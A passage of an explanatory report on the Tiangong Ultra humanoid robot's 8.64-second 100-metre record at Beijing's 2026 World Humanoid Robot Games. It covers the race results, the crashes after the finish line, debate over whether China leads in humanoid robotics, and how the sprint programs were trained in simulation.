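# The Tiangong Ultra sprint record as a sign of China's lead in humanoid robotics

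## What did Tiangong Ultra do, and who built it?

Tiangong Ultra is a Chinese humanoid robot. On 26 August 2026, a Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the National Speed Skating Oval in Beijing, in the last event of the second World Humanoid Robot Games. That was 0.94 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's human world record of 9.58 seconds, set in Berlin in 2009. News organisations in many countries reported the result, and a good number took it as a sign that China leads in humanoid robotics.

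A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, usually with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. An actuator, which combines a motor, gearing and electronics, moves each joint. Jiang and Baptista, who covered the final for Reuters, describe the Games as a public test bed for embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. Keeping balance at a sprint is a much narrower case of this than tidying a hotel room the robot has not seen before.

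X-Humanoid, a Beijing company founded in November 2023, developed Tiangong Ultra. Its formal name is the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, though some English-language reports call it the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. Its shareholders include state-owned enterprises, investment funds, the AI and cloud company Baidu and the robotics arm of Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, according to corporate data that Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano cite in their Reuters report of 25 August. Tiangong Ultra had already won the world's first half-marathon for humanoids in 2025, in an amateur's time of 2 hours 40 minutes.

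### The Games and the rules of the sprint

The Games ran from 22 to 26 August and drew 2,056 robots from 666 teams in 16 countries, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record at Beijing games* (2026). Most of the teams were Chinese. The first Games, in 2025, had 280 teams and about a quarter as many robots. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) lists 51 events. Thirty were contests such as running, football, weightlifting, fighting and dance. The other 21 imitated work, such as tightening screws, picking up beans, handling emergencies and serving in hotels. In one, a robot had 30 minutes to charge three vehicles and return every connector to its place.

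Organisers split the 100 metres into large-size and small-size classes. The 8.64-second time was set in the large class; the small-class winner finished in 11.98 seconds, according to Xinhua's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026), a set of captioned photographs from the finals.

The organising committee's rulebook for the 2025 Games, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), sets out which robots could enter the sprint and how officials timed it. Each robot needed a torso, arms, two legs and an onboard power supply. The distance from its effective centre of gravity to the soles of its feet had to be between 40 and 70 percent of its height, which limited how far designers could depart from human proportions. The robot started from a standing position and had to keep both feet on the ground until the gun. The clock stopped when any part of its torso reached the finish line, a rule the committee took from human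 athletics. If a robot fell, handlers could ask to set it upright, but the clock kept running.

For 2026, the time limit for the 100 metres dropped from three minutes to one. In 2025 teams could steer their sprinters by radio from beside the track, but the Beijing government (2026) announced in April that the race would now be fully autonomous. Its August guide exempts "the 100m and 400m hurdle races" from the autonomy rule. That wording is ambiguous, but it most likely refers to the obstacle races, so the flat sprint would still be autonomous.

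### From 21.50 seconds to 8.64

| Date | Round | Time (seconds) | Average speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Winning run at the first Games | 21.50 | 4.7 |
| 22 August 2026 | Opening heat | 9.39 | 10.6 |
| 25 August 2026 | Semifinal | 8.86 | 11.3 |
| 26 August 2026 | Final | 8.64 | 11.6 |

Bolt averaged 10.4 metres per second in Berlin. Most of the improvement came in the year between the two Games, and the time fell by another three quarters of a second over the four days in Beijing.

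Tiangong Ultra's main rival was Lightning, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor. When the two met in the opening heat, Lightning led early, but Tiangong Ultra passed it near the line. Lightning finished in 9.47 seconds, which is also faster than Bolt's world record. Guo Yijie, an X-Humanoid engineer, explained in Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) that Tiangong Ultra starts and accelerates more slowly than Lightning but reaches a higher top speed, so it gains ground in the second half of the race.

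Honor's robot Lightning also had a claim to be the best runner in the field. In April it won the 2026 humanoid half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record. It was then 169 centimetres tall with 95-centimetre legs, which Honor's researchers lengthened by 10 centimetres for the Games. On 25 August it ran 8.94 seconds, 0.08 seconds slower than Tiangong Ultra that day. But Tiangong Ultra robots took both gold and silver in the final, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026).

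AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) gives the winning time as 8.64 seconds, as do Reuters and Xinhua. There is a minor discrepancy in the semifinal time, which Reuters and AP report as 8.86 seconds. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai, relaying the state broadcaster CCTV, reports 8.85 in *8.64秒！机器人再破百米纪录* (2026).

The 2025 time matters more because the size of the year's improvement depends on it. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives the best time at the first Games as "over 12 seconds". Reuters reports 21.50 seconds, and the Beijing government, whose city hosted the event, reports 21.5. The Global Times figure looks like a mistake, perhaps from reversing the digits of 21, so 21.50 is the better figure.

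It is unclear whether the 2025 time of 21.50 seconds is the robot's actual running time. Under that year's rules, officials multiplied an autonomous robot's time by 0.8 before ranking it, to reward running without a remote control. If 21.50 was adjusted this way, the robot took about 26.9 seconds, and the improvement since then is larger. The 2026 time of 8.64 seconds is much less doubtful, because every sprinter was autonomous, so a discount would not have changed the ranking, and Reuters and AP both report it as a plain running time.

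Team names cause the most confusion. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) credits the 9.39 to a team called Tianzhuo, while Yicai lists all three of the 2026 times under Tianjiao, the team that won the final. AP states that one model, Tiangong Ultra, set all three records. X-Humanoid also includes among its Tiangong robots' results a 1,500-metre time that the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) lists under Tianzhuo, so Tianzhuo was evidently racing X-Humanoid's machines. Several teams likewise entered Honor's robot, the Lightning. The times from 9.39 to 8.64 were therefore set by one model, though more than one machine may have contributed.

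Global Times also reports that Tiangong robots from other teams ran 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in the heats, both slower than the 8.86. If so, the 9.39 was the most publicised run of the opening round but not the fastest.

The robot holds the Games record. Honor had reported that Lightning ran 9.32 seconds in a test before the heats, but nobody treated that as the mark to beat because it did not happen in competition. Robots race in their own classes and under their own conditions, and Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that their times do not officially replace human records. Bolt's 9.58 seconds is still the fastest human time over 100 metres.

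### What happened after the finish line

Several of the robots in the final, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line. Sparks flew from some of them, and staff sprayed the robots with fire extinguishers. AP reports that almost all of the finalists left on stretchers.

The earlier rounds had gone much the same way. After its 9.39-second run, the robot lost its balance and hit the buffer wall hard, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). A photograph from that day's large-class heats, published by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, shows one robot on fire beside another that has fallen. After its 8.86-second run, the robot struck a thick mat and collapsed. AP's *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record at Beijing* (2026) describes sparks flying from its waist, and Baptista and colleagues saw a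 small fire in its torso. In the other semifinal, a robot broke apart mid-race.

The length of the hall may partly explain the use of a barrier, which is simpler than having the robot brake before the bend. The organising committee's plan for the 2025 track has straights of 110.43 metres, which leaves about ten metres for stopping after a 100-metre race. If the 2026 track had the same dimensions, a robot crossing the line at its average speed of 11.6 metres per second would have had to brake at around 6.7 metres per second squared, roughly two thirds of the acceleration of gravity, to stop before the bend. Its speed at the line was probably higher than this average, so it would have had to brake even harder.

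The scoring also gives teams no reason to prevent the crashes. Officials take the time when the torso reaches the line, and a robot keeps its result even if it catches fire a second later. The crashes do not cast doubt on the 8.64-second time, but it came from one all-out run by a machine that did not have to stop safely or be fit to run again.

### Tiangong's other results

X-Humanoid claimed to have beaten three more human records during the Games. On 23 August Tiangong Ultra won the large-class 400 metres in 38.15 seconds. The human record, held by Wayde van Niekerk of South Africa, is 43.03 seconds. The other three finalists all used Honor's Lightning and finished between 39.45 and 40.08 seconds. A Tiangong robot also ran the 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, compared with the human record of 3 minutes 26 seconds and the winning time of 6 minutes 34.40 seconds at the 2025 Games.

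The Tiangong robots slow down much less than humans as races get longer. From 100 metres to 1,500 metres, the average speed in the human records drops by about 30 percent, from 10.4 to 7.3 metres per second, while the robots' average drops by about 8 percent, from 11.6 to 10.6. Humans come closest to the robots' speed in the 100 metres, but even there Bolt's average was lower than a Tiangong robot's over 1,500. A motor does not tire as a muscle does, though it can overheat or drain its battery, and a robot that has reached a fast, stable stride can hold it for minutes.

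Tiangong Ultra reached 2.88 metres in the standing high jump, compared with 0.96 metres for the 2025 winner. The result is only loosely comparable with the human high jump record. Human high jumpers take a run-up and arch over a bar one part of the body at a time. Under the 2025 rules, robots jumped from a standstill with both feet, and officials measured the height of the lowest point of the robot's body at the top of the jump.

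The 400-metre obstacle race gives a sense of how much the flat track helps. A team from X-Humanoid also won that race, on 24 August, but its time of 4 minutes 11.44 seconds was more than six times Tiangong Ultra's time over the same distance without obstacles. In *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), Guo, who leads the development of Tiangong Ultra, said the hardest part of the obstacle race is controlling the robot's whole body using what it senses around it. He said that falls are normal in the race and that the team trains its robots to get up again.

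## Who reads the record as a sign of a Chinese lead, and what do they argue?

Reuters linked the sprint most directly to China's national standing. In a 10 September article that draws on an interview with Guo, Baptista calls the run "a rare window into China's growing lead in humanoid robotics" and attributes that lead to state-backed research, deep supply chains and intense competition.

Baptista attributes faster progress in "machine mobility", or how well robots move, to the three causes, but adds that the industry is struggling to turn demonstrations into useful workers. This supports a Chinese lead in movement, which is only one part of humanoid robotics.

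Baptista has more evidence for some of the causes than for others. X-Humanoid has state-owned investors, and its headquarters are in Yizhuang, a development zone in southeast Beijing where the city shows off its robotics industry. The engineers' all-night repairs and tests between races fit the point about competition. On supply chains, Baptista offers little more than the fact that Yizhuang has long been home to carmakers and now has a cluster of robot companies. Baptista also doesn't compare Tiangong Ultra with any foreign robot, and a claim about a national lead would need that comparison. Baptista provides the three causes as background, and the sprint itself doesn't establish any of them.

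Guo claimed less than the article did. He told Baptista that his team now wants "high reliability and high usability", and he compared today's humanoids to the earliest cars, which engineers first had to make controllable. X-Humanoid has not disclosed how many of its robots it has sold or deployed.

### Supply chains, scale and national plans

*Humanoid 'Olympics' reveal why the US can't compete with China's robots* (Thompson, 2026), published by the technology site New Atlas, makes the claim in the strongest terms. Thompson acknowledges that the sprinters and boxers drew most of the interest, but finds the more important evidence outside the sporting arena. Thompson attributes the American difficulty to China's advanced "tech ecosystem", and New Atlas lists the robotics supply chain and the car industry among the article's topics. A link between the two industries is plausible, since cars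 and humanoids both need motors, batteries and sensors. Still, the event is limited evidence that the US "can't compete", because most of the teams were Chinese.

Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI policy in the office of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a more careful comparison. TechNode's *China's humanoid robot boom Part III* (2026) reports her view that Chinese companies are moving faster and at greater scale than American rivals "at this stage". Speed and scale can be measured, and "at this stage" leaves open who will be ahead once humanoids can do useful work, which TechNode calls the industry's biggest challenge.

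Chinese state media link the running results to national planning. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) presents Tiangong Ultra's 9.39-second heat alongside the 19 August stock market debut in Shanghai of Unitree, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, and ties both to government policy. Embodied intelligence first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2025, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more funding and risk-sharing in such industries.

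Xinhua quotes two people who make very different arguments. Jiang Guangzhi, of Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, said that every extra centimetre or kilogram in the contests reflects engineers' improvements to joint motors and reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. It is reasonable to infer better hardware from a better jump or lift. Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, went much further, placing China in the world's "first tier", with the largest market for using robots, the most complete supply chain and a leading edge in embodied AI algorithms. Robotera has an obvious interest in this being true, and the athletic results are very weak evidence about algorithms for general work. Another country could also be level with China in the first tier.

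China Daily's *One giant leap for humanoid kind* (2026) likewise starts from the broken sprint records and credits Chinese companies with leading advances in embodied intelligence. But it also quotes Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, who cautiously estimated that the technology's "ChatGPT moment", when it suddenly becomes useful to a mass of people, was still two to three years away at the earliest and five to ten at the slowest. Xiong Youjun, the chief executive of X-Humanoid, told Xinhua that the industry was on the eve of such a moment.

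Zhang (2026) also brings the crashes into the argument. In *Why we're no longer afraid of robots making fools of themselves*, an opinion piece for Global Times, Zhang contends that the Chinese public is now patient when robots fall over because it has confidence in the country's technology and better understands how technology develops. Zhang adds that this patience depends on visible progress, such as faster sprints. The problem is that a clean run and a fiery collision both count in China's favour. Public patience may be good for an industry, but it is weak evidence of how good the robots are.

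### From spectacle to trade leverage

The Hindustan Times went furthest beyond sport in interpreting the records. The summary of its article *What the robots are telling us* (1 September 2026) describes a visible shift in humanoids from engineering spectacle to "commercial and trade leverage". The article's listed topics include both Tiangong Ultra and Javier Sotomayor, the Cuban who holds the human high jump record, so the sprint is only one of the feats behind the claim.

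Open Magazine's *What's next for TianGong Ultra, the Chinese robot that outran Usain Bolt?* (2026) paraphrases the same article as describing a shift towards "potential commercial and industrial use". This is a much weaker claim because it leaves out trade and "potential" puts the commercial use in the future.

Trade leverage usually means bargaining power, which a government gains when it can threaten to withhold something that other countries need. That power depends on how hard it would be for foreign buyers to find another supplier or manage without the product. A shopping centre that rents a dancing robot can easily do without it, but a factory that relies on Chinese robots, or a foreign robot maker that relies on Chinese parts, would be in a much weaker position. Trade leverage could also mean simply that humanoids will earn a lot of money abroad. Morgan Stanley, in a report that Xinhua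 cites, predicts that they will become the next major driver of China's machinery exports within five to ten years. High export sales alone would not show how much foreign buyers depend on Chinese suppliers.

### Most of the sceptics agree that China is ahead

The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* is the most detailed of the sceptical pieces. The Hindustan Times republished it on 24 August, and so carried both a strong version of the commercial argument and a strong objection to it. According to the article's summary, China is ahead of its rivals but profits are a long way off.

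The Economist argues that Chinese companies have largely mastered the hardware but lack a good robot foundation model, a large AI model trained on varied data so that it can direct a robot through many tasks. Current models have a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the magazine estimates that matching the human body would require hundreds of billions. Training a model that large, it says, takes an enormous amount of data. Chatbot developers could use text from the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on physical tasks such as picking up a glass and filling it with coffee, so companies have to gather it by operating robots or recording people at work.

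This is slow and expensive. At a training centre in Wuhan, a robot that pours coffee for eight hours produces only three hours of useful data. Corey Chan of the bank HSBC estimates that such training costs 500 to 700 yuan an hour. The Economist cites an estimate that a robot able to do many kinds of daily tasks would need 100 million hours. At Chan's prices, collecting all of those hours in training centres would cost 50 to 70 billion yuan, or roughly $7 billion to $10 billion. The state already supports about four fifths of the centres. The Economist expects China to keep its lead in collecting data, but thinks a commercial market for humanoids is unlikely to emerge this decade.

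The argument explains well why today's robots have few uses, but its forecast is less secure because the timing depends on how much data a useful robot needs and how much of it must come from real machines. The Economist notes that American companies are trying cheaper methods. Tesla is reportedly training robots in its own warehouses, and other firms are using videos of people moving. If those methods work well, useful humanoids could arrive sooner, and China's network of training centres would be less of an advantage. Wang's quickest estimate also puts the breakthrough before 2030, although the slow end of the range fits The Economist's forecast.

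On 24 August, Global Times published a direct reply, *For the prospects of robotics, industry vitality speaks louder than skepticism* (2026). It concedes that data is a bottleneck but argues that one cannot judge a young industry on cost alone. It points to the range of companies in China's robotics industry, to the scale of production and to Unitree's profits, which it takes as proof that humanoids have commercial value. It also compares doubts about humanoids with early doubts about industrial robots, whose costs fell dramatically once factories adopted them widely.

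Unitree's profits show that customers will pay more for its robots than they cost to make, but not what the customers gain from them. The Economist reports that up to 70 percent of the humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026 may have gone to training centres, where they produce data for robot companies. A manufacturer can profit from such sales for years before its robots do enough useful work in a factory or shop to justify their price. Global Times blurs the difference between training and useful work by describing Chinese deliveries as robots in "real world scenarios". It also reported about twice as many shipments for the first half of the year as Xinhua did on the same day.

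The comparison with industrial robots has a similar weakness. Factories bought industrial robots in large numbers because the machines could already do particular jobs, such as welding, and mass production then made them cheaper. Developers of most humanoids still have to find a job the robot can do well enough to justify its price.

Reuters had reported much the same problem before Baptista's article on the sprint. For *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job* (2026), Chen, Baptista and Park visited a training centre in southern China where a dozen people in headsets guide some of more than 100 humanoids. Half a dozen executives and researchers told them that the robots lack the intelligence for general-purpose work, although the journalists describe the hardware as "world-beating". They write that public funding and factory investment are outpacing what the robots can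 do outside rehearsed demonstrations. Kevin Xu, founder of the investment firm Interconnected Capital, was certain that the industry would consolidate. That complicates Baptista's later point about competition, because rivalry can speed up engineering and still leave many competitors without a viable business.

Other sceptics ask the same question about work. In *From podium to production line*, written for the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, Lee (2026) asks whether humanoids can become reliable and economically viable workers. CNA's *China's robots are leaving the exhibition floor. Now comes the hard part* (2026) says that turning capable machines into viable businesses is a major test. Open Magazine says the sprint does not show that a robot can do a complicated job for hours, deal safely with people or cope with unpredictable surroundings.

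The Financial Times columnist Zijing Wu objects instead, in *China's real robot revolution is not about humanoids* (2026), that people are watching the wrong machines. According to OODA Loop's digest of the column, Wu describes the Games and the robotics conference held alongside them as resembling, at times, "an expensive comedy reel". Wu grants that the spectacle drew attention to real progress and added to the excitement that helped Unitree go public. But Wu considers China's advance in industrial robots, the less glamorous machines that repeat the same task all day in factories, more important. Wu argues that China is using its strength in scaling up production and building supply chains to challenge the global market for these robots.

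This leaves one of Baptista's three causes, Chinese supply chains, unchallenged. Wu and Baptista both think they are a major strength, but they differ over which robots best show it. If Wu is right, a reader who judges Chinese robotics by the sprint could overrate its humanoids and underrate its factory robots.

### How much of the argument rests on the sprint

Much of this commentary appeared before the 8.64-second run. Thompson, Xinhua and Global Times published on 24 August, two days before the final, and Lee published on the 25th. The Economist's article opens with a different robot, Unitree's Superman, which reached 12.66 metres per second on 17 August and then ran into a wall.

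The case for a Chinese lead predates the sprint, which gave it a larger audience. The Economist's *China humanoid robotics lead the world leveraging a deep supply chain* had already described the rapidly expanding supply chain behind China's humanoids. It had also warned that buyers wanted most of the robots purely for show, and that local governments were keeping many manufacturers in business.

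Baptista, Jiang and Zhang argue from athletic performance. They treat faster times, or better contest results generally, as evidence that engineers are improving the machines, and the results are good evidence of that. Thompson, China Daily, The Economist and Wu open with the Games or a fast robot but base their arguments on other matters, such as supply chains, training data or factory automation, so finding a flaw in the sprint would do little to weaken them. The Hindustan Times argues from athletic records to trade leverage, but the records can't support that conclusion without evidence about who buys the robots and what else they could buy.

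### Four claims that need separate evidence

| Claim | Who makes or disputes it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| China leads in humanoid robotics | Baptista, Thompson and The Economist make it | A comparison with other countries in something specific, such as speed, shipments, software or work done |
| State backing, supply chains and competition explain the lead | Baptista names all three; Thompson and Wu stress production and supply | Signs that each cause made a difference, and that rival countries had less of it |
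| The lead has commercial value | Global Times makes it; The Economist doubts it for this decade | Customers who gain more from the robots than they pay, without relying on state money |
| The lead gives China leverage in trade | The Hindustan Times makes it | Foreign buyers who would struggle to replace Chinese robots or parts |

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. China could build the world's fastest humanoids and still lose money on them, which is close to what The Economist expects for the next few years. It could also have leverage through motors and gears that foreign robot makers need, even if an American company built the most capable finished robot. And state backing could explain high production without explaining a fast sprint, because paying for thousands of robots is different from funding the research behind one very good runner.

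## How did the robot get so fast?

Tiangong Ultra combined a powerful body with a running program that X-Humanoid trained in simulation, and it became about three times as fast in one year. *Unitree's humanoid H1 robot reaches 10.1 m/s in the 100m sprint*, which the German technology site heise online published before the 2026 Games, gives Tiangong Ultra's actual time in 2025 as 26.87 seconds, so the official 21.50 included the discount for autonomous robots. The robot's average speed rose from 3.7 metres per second to 11.57, compared with Bolt's 10.44.

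Baptista only outlines X-Humanoid's running programs, but X-Humanoid's methods are probably similar to those researchers have published in detail for other humanoids. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) describes using the same basic method to train another X-Humanoid robot, Tiangong 2.0 Pro, to walk while carrying boxes. The program trained in 4,096 parallel simulations with varied physics, then ran on the real robot without further training.

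### How a robot learns to run in simulation

*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of sprint training. It describes how a team from the Chinese robot maker Noetix and Tsinghua University trained a 1.8-metre humanoid to run 100 metres in 14 seconds.

Their running program is a small neural network with about 470,000 adjustable numbers. Fifty times a second, it receives the tilt and rotation of the torso, the angle and speed of each of the robot's 17 joints, and its own previous output. It uses the ten latest sets of readings because it is hard to tell from one set where the robot is in its stride. It then outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simpler controller sets the motor torques that move the joints towards those angles. The program uses no camera and no direct measurement of forward speed.

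Training sets the 470,000 numbers. In reinforcement learning, a simulated robot tries to run, the simulation scores each attempt with a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring movements become more likely. The engineers decide what to reward but never specify how the knee should move at each moment.

A simple reward for speed, which Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPRINT*, used to train Unitree's G1 humanoid, is

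reward = w × exp(−(target speed − actual speed)² / σ)

The reward is highest when the robot runs at the target speed and falls towards zero as its speed moves further from the target. The constant w sets how much matching the target speed counts relative to other goals, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. Huang and colleagues give matching the target speed a weight of 5, moving in the right direction a weight of 3 and a bonus for forward speed a weight of 2. They subtract points when the feet slide or come within 20 centimetres of each other, when a joint nears the end of its range, and when the motors use too much power.

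Part of the reward is usually for resembling a human runner. Huang and colleagues used 268 seconds of human motion capture and gave resemblance a fifth of the weight in the total reward. Wei and colleagues needed only five clips, 14 seconds in all. Their simulated robot did not need this reward to run fast. When they removed it, the robot's best average speed rose slightly, from 5.96 to 6.06 metres per second, but its gait became much less natural.

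Rewards that work for walking can fail at sprinting speeds. Engineers often reward a robot for turning at a commanded rate, but above about 4 metres per second each stride twists the torso from side to side, so this reward penalises ordinary running. Huang and colleagues instead measured the error in the direction of travel as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the robot's path and its target heading. In simulated turns at 6.5 metres per second, the robot ran in a circle with a radius of 24 metres with this method, compared with 147 metres with the usual reward.

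Training takes an enormous amount of practice but little time or hardware. Huang and colleagues ran 32,768 simulated robots at once for about 15 hours on eight consumer graphics cards. Wei and colleagues needed about 6.5 hours on one card. Both teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the program, so that one lucky attempt does not undo earlier learning. Wei and colleagues also raised the target speed in stages, starting from standing still. Without the stages, the best average speed dropped to 4.48 metres per second.

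*GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a finished walking program, replays its movements at several rhythms and trains a second program to blend and correct them. This lets one program cover walking, jogging and running, a range that a sprinter does not need.

A simulation never matches a real robot exactly, and a program can learn to exploit the simulation's errors. Engineers guard against this by varying the physics during training. Huang and colleagues changed the simulated robot's mass by up to 5 kilograms, shifted its centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres, delayed its motors' response by up to 20 milliseconds and gave it a random push every five to ten seconds. A program that can run under all these conditions has a good chance of working on the real robot. Wei and colleagues' program ran almost as fast on the real G1 as in simulation, averaging 5.91 metres per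 second compared with 5.96, at a target of 6.

Transfer was harder for Tiangong Ultra. On the morning of the final, Guo's team tested a newly trained program that worked repeatedly in trials but failed on the competition track. Differences between individual robots of the same model also caused trouble.

Simulation works well for sprinting because the main physics involves one body, a flat floor and the contact between them. Engineers can generate as much simulated practice as they want, so the shortage of training data that The Economist describes for household and factory tasks hardly affects a robot sprinting 100 metres.

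### What limits speed in the body

Once a program runs well, the motors can limit the robot's speed. At the highest speed that Huang and colleagues tested on the real robot, the hip and knee joints used about 99 percent of their maximum torque, or turning force, and the ankles about 90 percent. When they relaxed these limits in simulation, the robot ran faster. They applied the same method to a 1.36-metre robot with smaller actuators, which took 22 seconds to run 100 metres. Its shorter legs may have slowed it, but it too reached its torque limits.

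A motor also produces less torque as it approaches its maximum speed. This matters in a sprint because the leg on the ground must sweep backwards as fast as the body moves forwards, while still pushing hard. *BRIDGE* (2026), a project to design an open-source humanoid, measured how much torque each actuator could produce at each speed and enforced those limits during training. It avoided manufacturers' ideal peak figures because a program trained on them could learn a stride the real motors cannot produce.

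Longer legs let a robot run at the same speed with slower joint movement. Honor lengthened Lightning's legs from 95 to 105 centimetres before the Games. If a leg swings like a straight rod, that change reduces the hip speed needed for a given running speed by about a tenth, but the hip then needs about a tenth more torque to push equally hard against the ground.

A running robot's weight matters most near its feet. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Yanran Ding, a University of Michigan roboticist, explains that a robot loses energy every time a foot hits the ground, and that light shins and feet reduce the loss. The fastest half-marathon robots therefore had huge hip and knee motors but slim lower legs. The motors also have to speed up and slow down each leg on every stride, which takes more torque if the leg is heavy.

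Tiangong Ultra was not especially light. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) gives its weight as about 55 kilograms, whereas Baptista reports 75 kilograms in 2026. Baptista writes that its heavier legs limited early acceleration, but that past about 10 metres per second it could keep gaining speed and catch its rivals. Larger leg motors would explain both the slow start and the strong finish, though this is an inference.

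Heat matters more over longer distances. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that reached 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill. In an endurance test, heat weakened the magnetic field in its motors and increased the resistance of their windings, so the motors produced less torque until the robot could no longer support its stride.

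Honor's half-marathon robot, Lightning, shows how engineers deal with heat. It averaged about 7 metres per second, much slower than a sprint, but it ran for 50 minutes, long enough for heat to build up. In *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (Liu and Hu, 2026), an Honor engineer says that a pump moved more than four litres of coolant a minute and that the joint motors reached a peak torque of 400 newton-metres. The leg motors in Huang and colleagues' robot peak at 330 newton-metres. Honor's Du Xiaodi told Fortune (2026) that the company had developed most of the cooling system itself. The business news site EqualOcean reports that Honor adapted the technology from its smartphones and moved the joints' centres of rotation to make the legs effectively longer.

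Ding considers the cooling a bigger achievement than the speed, because motors could already run fast over short distances. But motors have little time to heat up in an 8.64-second sprint, so torque and weight probably mattered more than cooling.

The body also has to survive the impacts. "Legs broke, waists broke," Guo said of earlier tests. At the Games, teams brought out backup machines while repair crews worked on damaged ones. Running near the torque limit leaves the robot little strength to recover from a stumble. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the robot recovered from every strong push at 5.5 metres per second, but at 6.5 it recovered from only 56 percent of backward pushes and 72 percent of sideways ones.

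### Three races, three running programs

Guo's team arrived at the Games with three running programs. One was well tested, while the other two were faster in theory but less proven. The robot used a different program in each race. Between races, engineers pushed the faster programs harder at their test site and adjusted the navigation and running controls.

The robot's time fell from 9.39 seconds in the heat to 8.86 in the semifinal, an improvement of 0.53 seconds. Guo estimates that the team had cut roughly half a second from the robot's starting response by the semifinal. If that estimate covers the same period, almost all of the improvement came from a faster start rather than faster running. A delay at the start adds the same amount of time whether the robot then runs at 10 metres per second or 17, so fixing it was an efficient way to improve.

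The team then concentrated on speed, and the robot gained another 0.22 seconds in the final. That raised its average speed by 2.5 percent, from 11.29 to 11.57 metres per second. Baptista credits the win to a faster reaction as well as late acceleration, so the gain did not come purely from running speed. Guo's half-second is approximate, and the program changed between races, so the times are not enough to work out exactly how much each adjustment contributed.

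Guo said Ultra began as an experiment in humanoid movement and was not originally designed to win a race. He argues that learning to run also helps a robot cope with different terrain. As an example, Baptista describes Omni, a smaller X-Humanoid robot that climbed from the first to the 17th floor of the company's headquarters in an internal test. The climb is weak evidence that sprint training transfers to stairs, because Omni is a different robot and may have used a different program. Huang and colleagues say their own running program would need sensors that detect the surroundings before it could handle stairs.

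### Energy and braking

Baptista reports that Ultra can exceed 17 metres per second, or about 61 kilometres per hour, which is plausible given its race time of 8.64 seconds. If the robot accelerated steadily to 17 metres per second and then held that speed, it would have to reach it after about 5.5 seconds, near the 47-metre mark, to finish in that time. The real acceleration was certainly less steady.

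A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. At 75 kilograms and 17 metres per second:

½ × 75 × 17² ≈ 10,800 joules, or 10.8 kilojoules

At the race average of 11.57 metres per second, the robot's kinetic energy is 5.0 kilojoules. A robot travelling about one and a half times as fast has more than twice as much energy to lose when it stops.

The battery can easily store this much energy. The one in Unitree's H1 holds 0.863 kilowatt-hours, according to heise online, nearly 290 times 10.8 kilojoules. Delivering the energy quickly is harder. In the simple model above, accelerating the body alone takes about 3.9 kilowatts just before top speed, and the battery must also supply the energy lost in the motors, in swinging the legs and at each foot strike. At 3.9 kilowatts, the H1's battery would last about 13 minutes.

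The distance a robot needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, gives:

17² / (2 × 5) ≈ 29 metres

This would take 3.4 seconds. Stopping from 17 metres per second in the estimated ten metres before the bend would require a deceleration of almost 14 metres per second squared, about 1.4 times the acceleration of gravity.

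Better software alone could not have solved this, because a robot braking on its feet depends on friction. If the greatest friction force equals the robot's weight, it cannot decelerate faster than about 9.8 m/s², so it would still need about 15 metres to stop from its top speed. It may have crossed the line more slowly than that, which would shorten the distance.

Guo said future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture. Lower weight would reduce the energy of a crash and the work the motors do. It would not shorten the stopping distance if grip limits braking, because a lighter robot also presses less firmly on the ground.

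### How companies measured their claimed speeds

Companies often advertise a robot's peak speed, which is always higher than its average over a race from a standing start. In April 2026, Unitree said its H1 had reached 10.1 metres per second. *Humanoid Robots Are Getting Faster* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that this was the robot's speed as it passed a timing device on an athletics track, and that the company acknowledged a possible error. Unitree did not publish a time for the full 100 metres. Even if the H1 had held 10.1 metres per second throughout, it would have taken 9.9 seconds, slower than Bolt. *Unitree's H1 robot runs 10 meters per second* (Wang, 2026) reports that the H1 also ran without its head and hands to go faster.

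Unitree's later robot, Superman, has 85-centimetre legs. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* reports a top speed of 12.66 metres per second and a standing jump of 2 metres, both from a company video. Unitree said it had developed the robot in just over three months, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree humanoid claims 12.66 m/s sprint and 2 meter jump*.

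| Robot | Speed (metres per second) | Type | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
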